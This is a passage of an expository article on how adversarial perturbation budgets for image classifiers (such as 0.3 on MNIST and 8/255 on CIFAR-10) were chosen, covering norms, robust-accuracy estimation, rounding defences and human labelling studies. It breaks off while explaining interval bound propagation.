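# Perturbation budgets in adversarial robustness: how values such as 8/255 were chosen and what they commit to

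## What a perturbation budget is and what stating one commits to

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers who test classifiers against such pictures have to limit how much the attacker may alter, since an attacker without a limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, measured in a stated way. The most common values in the literature are 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, 8/255 for the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for the photographs of ImageNet.

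Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) set no perturbation budget in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a different label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes averaged about 0.0065 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

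A search of this kind yields a distance for each image. A test with a budget instead requires someone to choose a distance beforehand, then checks whether any change within that distance fools the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives both as common ways to define robustness.

### The images and the two norms

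MNIST is the simplest of the three datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 255 (ink). The original scans were pure black and white, and the greys come only from resizing. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so an image contains 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is much larger. For the classification contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each with one of 1,000 categories. Classifiers commonly take these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528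 numbers.

Researchers usually divide all these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. One step of the original scale, a grey level, then has size 1/255, or about 0.0039. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one entry per pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the standard ways of measuring how big δ is, and two of them matter here:

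$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within distance ε of the original form a "ball" around it, excluding any with values outside the range from 0 to 1. In L∞ the ball is a cube, because each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. In L2 the squared changes can add up to at most ε², so a big change to a few values leaves little room to change the rest.

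A perturbation budget can be written as a fraction of the pixel range or in grey levels. A budget of 8/255 is 0.0314 of the range, so each pixel value can go up or down by up to eight grey levels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the MNIST budget as 0.3, a fraction of the range, and the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, in grey levels. Although 8 is the larger number, the CIFAR-10 budget is smaller by a factor of almost ten.

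To compare an L∞ budget with L2 distances, suppose the attacker moves all n values by the full ε. The L2 length of that change is ε√n.

| Dataset | Values per image (n) | Usual L∞ budget | In grey levels | L2 length of a full-budget change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 = 0.0314 | 8 | 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 = 0.0157 | 4 | 4/255 × √150528 = 6.1 |

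ImageNet's L∞ budget is half that of CIFAR-10, yet a change that uses the full budget on every value is three and a half times as long in L2, because the image has 49 times as many values. Researchers therefore set L2 budgets separately. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to change every value by 2.3 grey levels or a single value by half its range, so neither this L2 ball nor the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) groups 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 under one "medium" setting, although the two are not equivalent.

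### Robust accuracy, and how people estimate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget, so a single failure makes the image count as an error. This worst-case rule gives very different results from a test with random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, the classifier still labeled 51% correctly. An attacker's changes reduced accuracy to zero at about a sixteenth of that size.

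Nobody can check a whole ball by brute force. The 8/255 ball around a CIFAR-10 image allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or up to roughly 10^3780 different 8-bit images. There is also no known shortcut for computing robust accuracy exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, that this calculation is NP-hard even for very small networks. In practice, people compute upper or lower bounds on robust accuracy.

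Attacks give the upper bound on robust accuracy. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds which way to move each pixel value to raise the classifier's loss (its measure of error), takes a small step that way, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but a better attack may succeed where this one didn't. On one CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The drop can be much larger. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, and to 7.4% when they reran one of the four with more restarts.

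Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It proves that the classifier's answer stays the same everywhere in the ball around a given image, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. The proof covers only the images checked, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this leaves open what happens on any other image, which is usually what one wants to know. Certified accuracy is also often well below the accuracy measured under attack.

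The budget enters into training as well as testing. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, solves a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization searches for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss L on image x with label y, and the outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that loss. For MNIST, training used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 inside a ball of radius 0.3. The resulting model scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

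Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing ε. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, reports CIFAR-10 results for four training budgets. Accuracy under a ten-step attack is 66.9% at 4/255, 48.6% at 8/255, 37.3% at 12/255 and 27.1% at 16/255. Accuracy on unperturbed images also falls, from 87.9% at 4/255 to 67.7% at 16/255, so choosing a larger budget means accepting more mistakes on ordinary images.

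In the formula, the label y does not depend on δ, so the original image's label is treated as correct for every perturbed image inside the ball. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on adversarial examples before this formula was current. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), they compared the procedure to a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Seen that way, ε is the distance over which one trusts the copied label.

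### Four reasons for choosing a number

Papers that defend their budget at all tend to give one of these reasons:

- The change is too small for the sensor to record. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, a classifier has no good reason to react to anything smaller.
- People cannot see the change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial examples this way, as pairs of inputs that look identical to the human eye.
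- The change cannot alter the true label. A picture of a frog with visible speckle on it is still a picture of a frog, and a classifier ought to say so.
- Earlier papers used the same number. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) works mainly at 4/255, then repeats its comparison at 8/255 because that value is "commonly used" on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

These reasons support different budgets. Sensor precision justifies at most one grey level, which is below all three standard values. Visibility allows somewhat more, depending on the picture and the viewing conditions. Label preservation can allow much more, since people still recognise things through noise they can plainly see. Precedent supports whatever value was used first, so the justification depends on why the earlier paper chose it. A budget justified by one of these reasons isn't necessarily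 justified by another, though papers often treat invisibility and label preservation as the same. Szegedy and colleagues did so at the start of the field, when they wrote that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally change an image's class. It is sound to infer that an invisible change preserves the label, but a change that preserves the label may still be visible.

### What the number commits its author to

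A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to "think carefully and justify" any such bound. A researcher who reports robust accuracy at, say, 8/255 in L∞ in effect asserts that every image within that distance of an original keeps the original's label, that one radius suits every image in the dataset, and that L∞ is the right way to measure change. The researcher makes no claim about images beyond that distance.

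The assertion about labels is false whenever two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, because the image halfway between them lies within ε of both and would have to carry both labels. At ε = 0.5 this is true of every pair of images, since an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues use this as a sanity check, because no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget and a paper that reports otherwise has made a mistake. On natural images, the assertion starts to fail well below 0.5. They say that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Where the assertion is false, the test penalises a classifier for responding correctly to a changed image, and adversarial training teaches it to keep the original label.

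Images differ in how much they must change before they look like something else, and a single radius, though convenient, does not account for this. CIFAR-10 reduces the problem a little because Krizhevsky's classes leave pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck", which keeps the two apart. Russakovsky and colleagues say that some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are visually very similar, and a change that is harmless to a picture of a banana might matter more between two breeds of dog. Viewing conditions matter too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read marks on ballots, treats changes under 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen but allows 16/255 for physical ballots.

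On the choice of norm, Carlini and Wagner wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure" of what looks similar to people, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures to future research. On MNIST, two norms can give very different impressions of how large a change is. Changing every pixel by the full budget of 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, while Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9. By L2, the attacker can therefore change an image nearly enough to turn one digit into another. The L∞ budget is far too small for that, because background would have to become ink, a change close to 1.0 in each affected pixel. But L∞ also counts some harmless changes as large. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes some values along its edges by almost the full range, far over budget, though anyone would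 read the same digit.

A stated budget makes no claim about changes outside it, so critics cannot refute a defence by using such changes. If a defence promises to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues write, an attack that exceeds that limit or uses L∞ instead may teach something useful but has not broken the defence. Accuracy can fall sharply just beyond the budget, as it does for the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which holds up for budgets up to the 0.3 used in its training. A real attacker has no reason to stay within the budget or to work in L∞ at all. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend testing with a fixed budget because a classifier that fails such a test would almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, even though passing does not show that it would survive one.

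## MNIST: why 0.3 of the pixel range

The MNIST budget of 0.3 grew out of an earlier budget of 0.25, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to attack digit classifiers in 2014. Their paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, a single-step relative of PGD that moves every pixel by the full ε. Under this attack, softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, one of the stronger neural networks of the time, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

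Sensor precision could not justify a change this large, so Goodfellow and colleagues gave a separate reason in a footnote. They wrote that MNIST images contain greys but are "essentially binary", with each pixel standing for "ink" or "no ink". They argued that a classifier should therefore handle changes within a range of width 0.5 (up to 0.25 in either direction), and noted that people can read such images without difficulty.

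At a budget of 0.25, a blank pixel can rise no higher than 0.25 and a fully inked one can fall no lower than 0.75, which leaves a gap of 0.5. At 0.3 the gap is 0.4, and it closes only when the budget reaches 0.5. The ink argument therefore supports any budget below 0.5 and gives no reason to prefer 0.25 or 0.3. The remark about human readers could have set a tighter limit, but Goodfellow and colleagues reported no experiment to support it.

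"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also used 0.25 for training. A maxout network trained partly on adversarial images with perturbations of that size misclassified 17.9% of such images, down from 89.4%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates on adversarial images of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

### From 0.25 to 0.3

An early use of 0.3 came in February 2016, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), a team that included Goodfellow, wanted to fool a classifier without seeing inside it. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, a company whose online service trained classifiers for its users, and had the finished classifier label a few thousand images. They used those labels to train a substitute network, made adversarial examples for the substitute with the fast gradient sign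 method, and sent them to MetaMind. They tried several values of ε, and at 0.3 MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples.

Papernot and colleagues asserted, without measuring it, that this perturbation was "not affecting human recognition". They also treated ε as a setting for the attacker to tune, since a larger value fools the classifier more often but is easier for people to notice. They used 0.4 when comparing designs for the substitute network, so 0.3 was not yet a fixed limit. They also used 0.3 on colour pictures of traffic signs and called the result hard for humans to distinguish. But they had first divided those pictures' pixel values by their standard deviation, so 0.3 no longer meant 30% of the pixel range.

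Mądry and colleagues adopted 0.3 for both training and testing in 2017. They wrote in general terms that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity and cited the 2014 paper for the L∞ ball, but they gave no reason for choosing 0.3. Their results made the value famous. With ordinary training, a network of the same design labeled 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a fast gradient sign attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under that attack. One run of PGD with 40 steps reduced its accuracy to 93.2%, and the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts, reduced it to 89.3%.

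In *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues from the same group invited anyone to attack their network, provided that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Again, they gave no reason for the limit. They first published the code but kept the network's parameters secret, and the best attack under those conditions left accuracy at 92.76%. In October 2017 they released the parameters and opened a second leaderboard, which started with an attack that left accuracy at 89.62%. By August 2021 the best attack had lowered this to 88.00%, and the challenge closed in May 2022. A drop of less than two points in almost four years of public attacks is strong evidence that the network is robust within the budget, but it is no evidence that 0.3 was the right budget, since the challenge didn't accept attacks under any other limit.

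*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) comes closer to giving a reason. It stopped at 0.3 because this was "a common upper limit" for changes that people do not easily perceive, but it cited no experiment for this. The claim is hard to reconcile with *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017), which found the noise "visually obvious" in digits altered by PGD at 0.3.

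Sharma and Chen also supplied a practical reason, though only after the fact. They repeated the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues at ten budgets, testing each network with the same attack that had trained it:

| Training budget | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

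The network trained at 0.4 learned nothing, scoring 11.35%, the accuracy of answering "1" for every test image. Nearly all the larger budgets gave the same figure, so 0.3 was the largest value tried at which this training method worked. That would be an understandable reason to choose 0.3, but Mądry and colleagues never gave it. It would also apply only to one training method, and it wouldn't settle whether a digit changed by 0.4 should keep its original label.

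### Goodfellow's later defence of large budgets

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a keynote lecture given at a security workshop four years after the footnote, contains the fullest account of what such a budget is for. Goodfellow reasoned that because attackers can send a classifier any image, researchers would want to measure its accuracy on all possible images. But accuracy requires correct labels, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. As a cheaper substitute, researchers can copy each test image's label to the whole ball around it, as the 2014 paper had suggested, and score the classifier on all those images.

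On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ball covers more of the space of images. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes too small to see. He preferred to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make the model err, with no requirement that the change be small. He thought better measures of perceptual similarity were worth having only if they helped researchers label more images or describe a real threat more accurately.

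The distance measure should put altered versions of a digit close to the original and different digits far away. To compare how well norms do this, Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The comparison also included L0, the number of pixels that differ, and L1, the sum of the sizes of the changes.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
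|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 (closest pair by L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 (closest by L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest by L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest by L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with uniform random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is still plainly a 4, but its L2 distance from the original is 4.8, while a 4 and a 9 can be as close as 2.83. An L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a 9, and the label copied from the original would be wrong for it. In L∞, the noisy 4 is closer to the original than a different digit is, at 0.3 compared with at least 0.76. An L∞ limit prevents the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels, which is how one would erase a stroke or draw a new one. Goodfellow added that L0 and L1 can do better on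 other examples and that his warning was mainly against L2. He also limited the case for L∞ to recognising objects in pictures. For malware, the natural choice would be to allow edits that preserve the program's function.

The table also gives a rough ceiling for ε of 0.38, because the closest 4 and 9 are 0.76 apart and the balls around them meet at half that distance. The standard budget of 0.3 is below this ceiling, but 0.4 is above it. A budget below the ceiling doesn't guarantee that a digit keeps its label, because an attacker can draw a digit that resembles no particular image in the dataset. Researchers have since made images within 0.3 of an original that people label differently from the original. Goodfellow did not use the table to derive 0.3, which appears in it only as the size of the noise.

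He also described the exercise as a "toy game" for basic research, useful because it is clear and hard to win, but irrelevant to most practical security. He had hoped that some simple idea would solve the game and also do well on images outside the ball, where nobody can easily measure performance. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the quantity being measured, and they failed outside the ball. On MNIST, we can see in some detail how a network can win the game this way.

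### Rounding as a solution to MNIST

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel before doing anything else:

$$r(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } x_i < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a fully inked pixel from 1 to 0.7. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original value in both cases. If the original image contains only zeros and ones, rounding cancels every change below 0.5, so the classifier receives the same image it would have received without an attack. This is true even if the classifier has learned little about the shapes of digits.

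Real MNIST images also have some grey pixels, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push a pixel across the 0.5 threshold only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) counted about 82% of MNIST pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. On those figures, the attacker can flip roughly 60 of an image's 784 pixels.

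Eykholt and colleagues then measured how far rounding gets. They tested four networks of the same design with PGD, two of them trained normally and two adversarially at 0.3:

| Network | Clean digits | Attack at 0.3 | Attack at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, with rounding | 98.9% | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.0% | 89.7% | 34.9% |
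| Adversarial training, with rounding | 99.3% | 91.1% | 87.1% |

Rounding the pixels takes one line of preprocessing and raises an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 74.6%, without any adversarial examples in training. A network with rounding reached 80% robust accuracy after about three minutes of training, compared with 96 minutes for adversarial training alone. The choice of budget affects the networks differently, as the last column shows. A slightly larger ε lets the attacker flip only a few more grey pixels, so the rounding network loses ten points, whereas the network of Mądry and colleagues loses more than half of its accuracy just past the ε it was trained for.

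Mądry and colleagues found that their own network had learned something similar. When they inspected its first layer, only 3 of the 32 filters were in use, and each of those had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter computes

$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. This is a soft threshold, because the output stays at zero until x is large enough. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot affect the output at any pixel that starts below 0.2. Nobody had programmed this in, and adversarial training had arrived at it alone. Mądry and colleagues also tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. Full rounding may succeed where that attempt failed because it also flattens changes to inked pixels, which still pass through a soft threshold.

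Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) had already pointed out, in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, that systems for reading handwriting routinely convert scans to black and white first, as the makers of MNIST had done. They suggested that giving grey pixels to a classifier trained on almost binary images might explain nearly all the success of adversarial examples on this dataset.

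*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), from Mądry's group, formalizes this point. It studies an artificial problem with two classes, in which every pixel is either fully on or fully off and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than chance. A classifier that rounds each pixel can learn from one example to withstand any L∞ change smaller than half the distance between on and off, with at most 1% error. The paper compares this with a problem in which pixel values vary continuously around each class's average. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy in that problem, but the number needed for robustness at a fixed budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, whatever the learning method.

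Their experiments agreed with the theory. A thresholding layer brought an ordinarily trained MNIST network close to the best known robustness at a budget of 0.1, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. They called L∞ robustness on MNIST "a particularly easy case" and conjectured that many successful MNIST defences relied on thresholding. This would explain why adversarial training gave about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST budget is almost ten times larger.

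If the ink argument is right, a digit classifier ought to ignore changes of this size, and rounding is a sensible way to do it. But it makes MNIST a worse test of defences in general, because a method can score well at 0.3 by exploiting a gap between ink and paper that photographs do not have. Rounding can also discard changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes pairs of digits that people label differently but that become identical once rounded. Grey pixels also remain a weak point. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) uses MNIST to test whether attackers can push pixels across the threshold in classifiers that work on binary inputs.

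### How much depends on 0.3 and on L∞

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the network of Mądry and colleagues with a wider range of attacks and concluded that it did "not much better than simple input binarization". This understates the difference at a budget of exactly 0.3, where the network kept 88% accuracy and a plain network with binarized inputs kept 64%. But Schott and colleagues also measured the median distance at which an attack succeeds, which doesn't require a budget. It was 0.34 for both networks and 0.08 for an undefended network.

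Schott and colleagues proposed a competing design that learns a separate model of what each digit looks like, then picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. The version with rounding kept 77% accuracy at 0.3, eleven points behind the network of Mądry and colleagues, but the median perturbation needed to fool it was larger, at 0.44. According to Schott and colleagues, a budget of 0.35 would have put their design clearly ahead. Which defence counted as the best on MNIST therefore depended on a 0.05 difference in a budget that nobody had justified.

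Changing the norm made a larger difference. With an L2 budget of 1.5, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 35% accuracy, compared with 80% for the new design without rounding. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount, the Mądry network's accuracy fell to 0%, below the 19% of an undefended network. Changing four pixels was enough to make it misclassify half of the digits.

Mądry and colleagues had reported much better results in L2, with good accuracy even at 4.5. Their attack, PGD, follows the gradient of the loss, but a threshold gives no gradient for a pixel well below it. Schott and colleagues used an attack that needs only the classifier's predictions, and it succeeded at a median L2 distance of 1.4. Thresholding protects against many small changes and makes some large ones hard for gradient methods to find, but it does little against an attacker who can change a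 few pixels enough to cross the threshold.

Sharma and Chen built their attack around that last weakness. They objected that the challenge's limit of 0.3 constrained the attacker unrealistically, and dropped it. Their method searches for a change that fools the classifier while keeping a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms small, which favours large changes to a few pixels. They generated the images using three undefended networks, then tested them on the network of Mądry and colleagues. At a low-distortion setting, 39.9% of the images fooled it. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.8, far over the limit, but the total change per image was only 19.2, equivalent to changing 24 pixels by 0.8 each. At a stronger setting, 94.5% succeeded, with a total change of 34.3.

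PGD fooled the network almost every time when allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.8, but its changes added up to 270.5 per image. Sharma and Chen show examples from PGD and their own attack side by side, at about the same L∞ size. Theirs look far cleaner than the PGD images, which are covered in noise. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because nobody proposes 0.8 as a budget for PGD. But PGD also leaves visible noise at the permitted 0.3, where it did not fool the network.

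These results count against L∞ as a measure of how altered a digit looks, as Sharma and Chen intended, though they don't show that the defence fails within its own L∞ limit. It is less clear whether they count against using L∞ to decide when an altered image can keep the original's label. Sharma and Chen's low-distortion changes averaged 19.2 in L1 and 2.6 in L2, while the closest pairs of different digits in Goodfellow's table are 19.9 apart in L1 and 2.83 in L2. Most digits are much further from their neighbours than that, so most of the altered images probably kept their labels. But changes of this size can turn one digit into another if they fall in the right places, and Sharma and Chen judged the results themselves, by eye.

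## MNIST at 0.4: a proven guarantee over images that people label differently

Only people can settle whether an altered digit still has its old label, and one research group asked them in two papers. The first, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, used digits altered within the standard budget of 0.3. The second, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), added a budget of 0.4 and a classifier that other researchers had proved robust at 0.4. The proof was correct, but the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the digits edited by hand within that budget.

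### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues start with an ideal labelling oracle, O, which gives every recognisable image its correct label and gives other images no label. For digits, people stand in for the oracle. They then consider an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, and an altered version x* within the budget.

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x). The classifier changes its answer when it should have kept it.
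- In an invariance-based adversarial example, f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) is a different label from O(x). The classifier keeps its answer when it should have changed it.

The usual robustness test can find only sensitivity-based examples, because it treats the original label as correct throughout the ball. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already described invariance-based examples, without limiting the size of the change. It argued that networks ignore many changes that matter to the task and react to many that do not.

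A classifier that labels every image "3" is an extreme case. It has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, because no change to an image can alter its output, yet an attacker can turn a 3 into any other digit and the label will still be "3". Its low accuracy on ordinary digits would reveal the fault. However, the 2019 paper used an artificial problem to show that a classifier that is almost perfect on ordinary data can have a milder form of the same fault.

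The task is to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten of the coordinates. This hardly affects test accuracy, since ten coordinates out of 500 usually contribute little to the distance. But an attacker can start from a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ten ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere, which changes the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

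The attacker can do the opposite from the outer sphere, by shrinking the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarging the other ten to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but its classification changes. Each attack works from only one sphere, so a researcher who ran just the usual attack would conclude that points on the inner sphere were safe.

### The distance at which the label changes

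Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a new true label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a label other than } O(x) \,\}$$

If the budget ε is smaller than ε*(x), no allowed change can turn x into an image of another class, so a classifier should give the same answer for every recognisable image in the ball. But the budget excludes many larger changes that also preserve the label, such as shifting a digit sideways by one pixel, and a classifier that passes the test may still fail on those.

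Once the budget reaches ε*(x), the ball around x contains at least one image that people label differently from x. However well a classifier is trained, it can pass the robustness test at x only by misclassifying that image.

A better measure of distance might avoid both problems. The 2019 paper shows how poorly L2 distance can work on photographs, using an ImageNet picture of a tennis ball and a strawberry. One altered version, at an L2 distance of 24.3, looks the same as the original. Another, at 23.2, no longer contains the tennis ball. Any L2 budget large enough to allow the harmless change therefore also allows the harmful one.

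An ideal distance d would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels:

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad O(x_1) = O(x) \neq O(x_2)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance of this kind aligned with the oracle, and they prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each of the ten digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier could label any new image by copying the label of the closest example. That example would always show the same digit as the new image, so the classifier would make no mistakes, even on adversarial examples.

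The lemma doesn't count against small budgets, because perturbations within a small enough L∞ ball don't change an image's label. But it limits what we can expect from the better similarity measures that Mądry and colleagues left to future research. An imperfect measure could still improve on L∞, but a perfect one would eliminate the robustness problem it was meant to define.

### What people read at 0.3 and 0.4

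To find out whether L∞ budgets on MNIST exceed ε*(x), the researchers tried to change the true label within the budget. Their automatic method begins with a test digit and compares it with training images of other digits. Each training image can be rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to six pixels, sheared or resized, on the assumption that small adjustments like these do not change which digit it shows. The method picks a close match, t, and moves every pixel of the original towards it as far as the budget allows:

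$$x^*_i = x_i + \text{clip}(t_i - x_i,\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon)$$

Here "clip" limits the change in each pixel to at most ε. At 0.4, a blank pixel rises to 0.4 where the match has ink, and an inked pixel falls to 0.6 where the match is blank. The resulting image has a faint new stroke beside a faded old one. This procedure uses no information about any classifier and is designed only to change what people read.

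Other images at 0.4 were edited by hand. The budget gives a careful editor more room than the formula suggests, because the editor can fade an unwanted stroke to 0.6 and darken the blank area around it to 0.4. This leaves a contrast of only 0.2, while the other strokes can stay at full strength.

Forty people then labelled the digits. In the 2019 study, half of the images that they saw were unaltered, and they read these almost perfectly: everyone gave the dataset's label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two. The altered digits gave these results:

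| Images | Budget (L∞) | Share to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | none | 0% |
| Automatic method | 0.3 | 21% |
| Automatic method | 0.4 | 37% |
| Edited by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

At 0.3, the 2019 paper's table reports new labels for 21% of images, apparently counting those where a new label was the most common answer. Under a stricter rule requiring at least 70% of viewers to agree, 14 of the 100 images had a new label, 74 kept the old one, and 12 had no consensus. By either count, the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is too large for some digits. A stronger attack with the same budget might also change some of the 74 labels, since the paper describes this attack as much simpler than its other one, which changes a few pixels by any amount. That other attack altered 26 pixels on average, and people gave 55% of the results a new label.

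### A correct proof of a different claim

The certified classifier came from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their method builds on interval bound propagation, which follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Every pixel starts as an interval, with the original value at its centre and a half-width r equal to the budget. A layer with weights W and constants b turns centres c and half-widths r into

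$$c' = Wc + b \qquad\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. If a unit subtracts one pixel from another, for example, two half-widths of 0.4 add up to 0.8. An activation function then sets any negative values to zero, and the calculation moves on to the next layer. At the end it gives a lower limit on how far the score for the original label exceeds the score for each of the other nine. If all nine limits are positive, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

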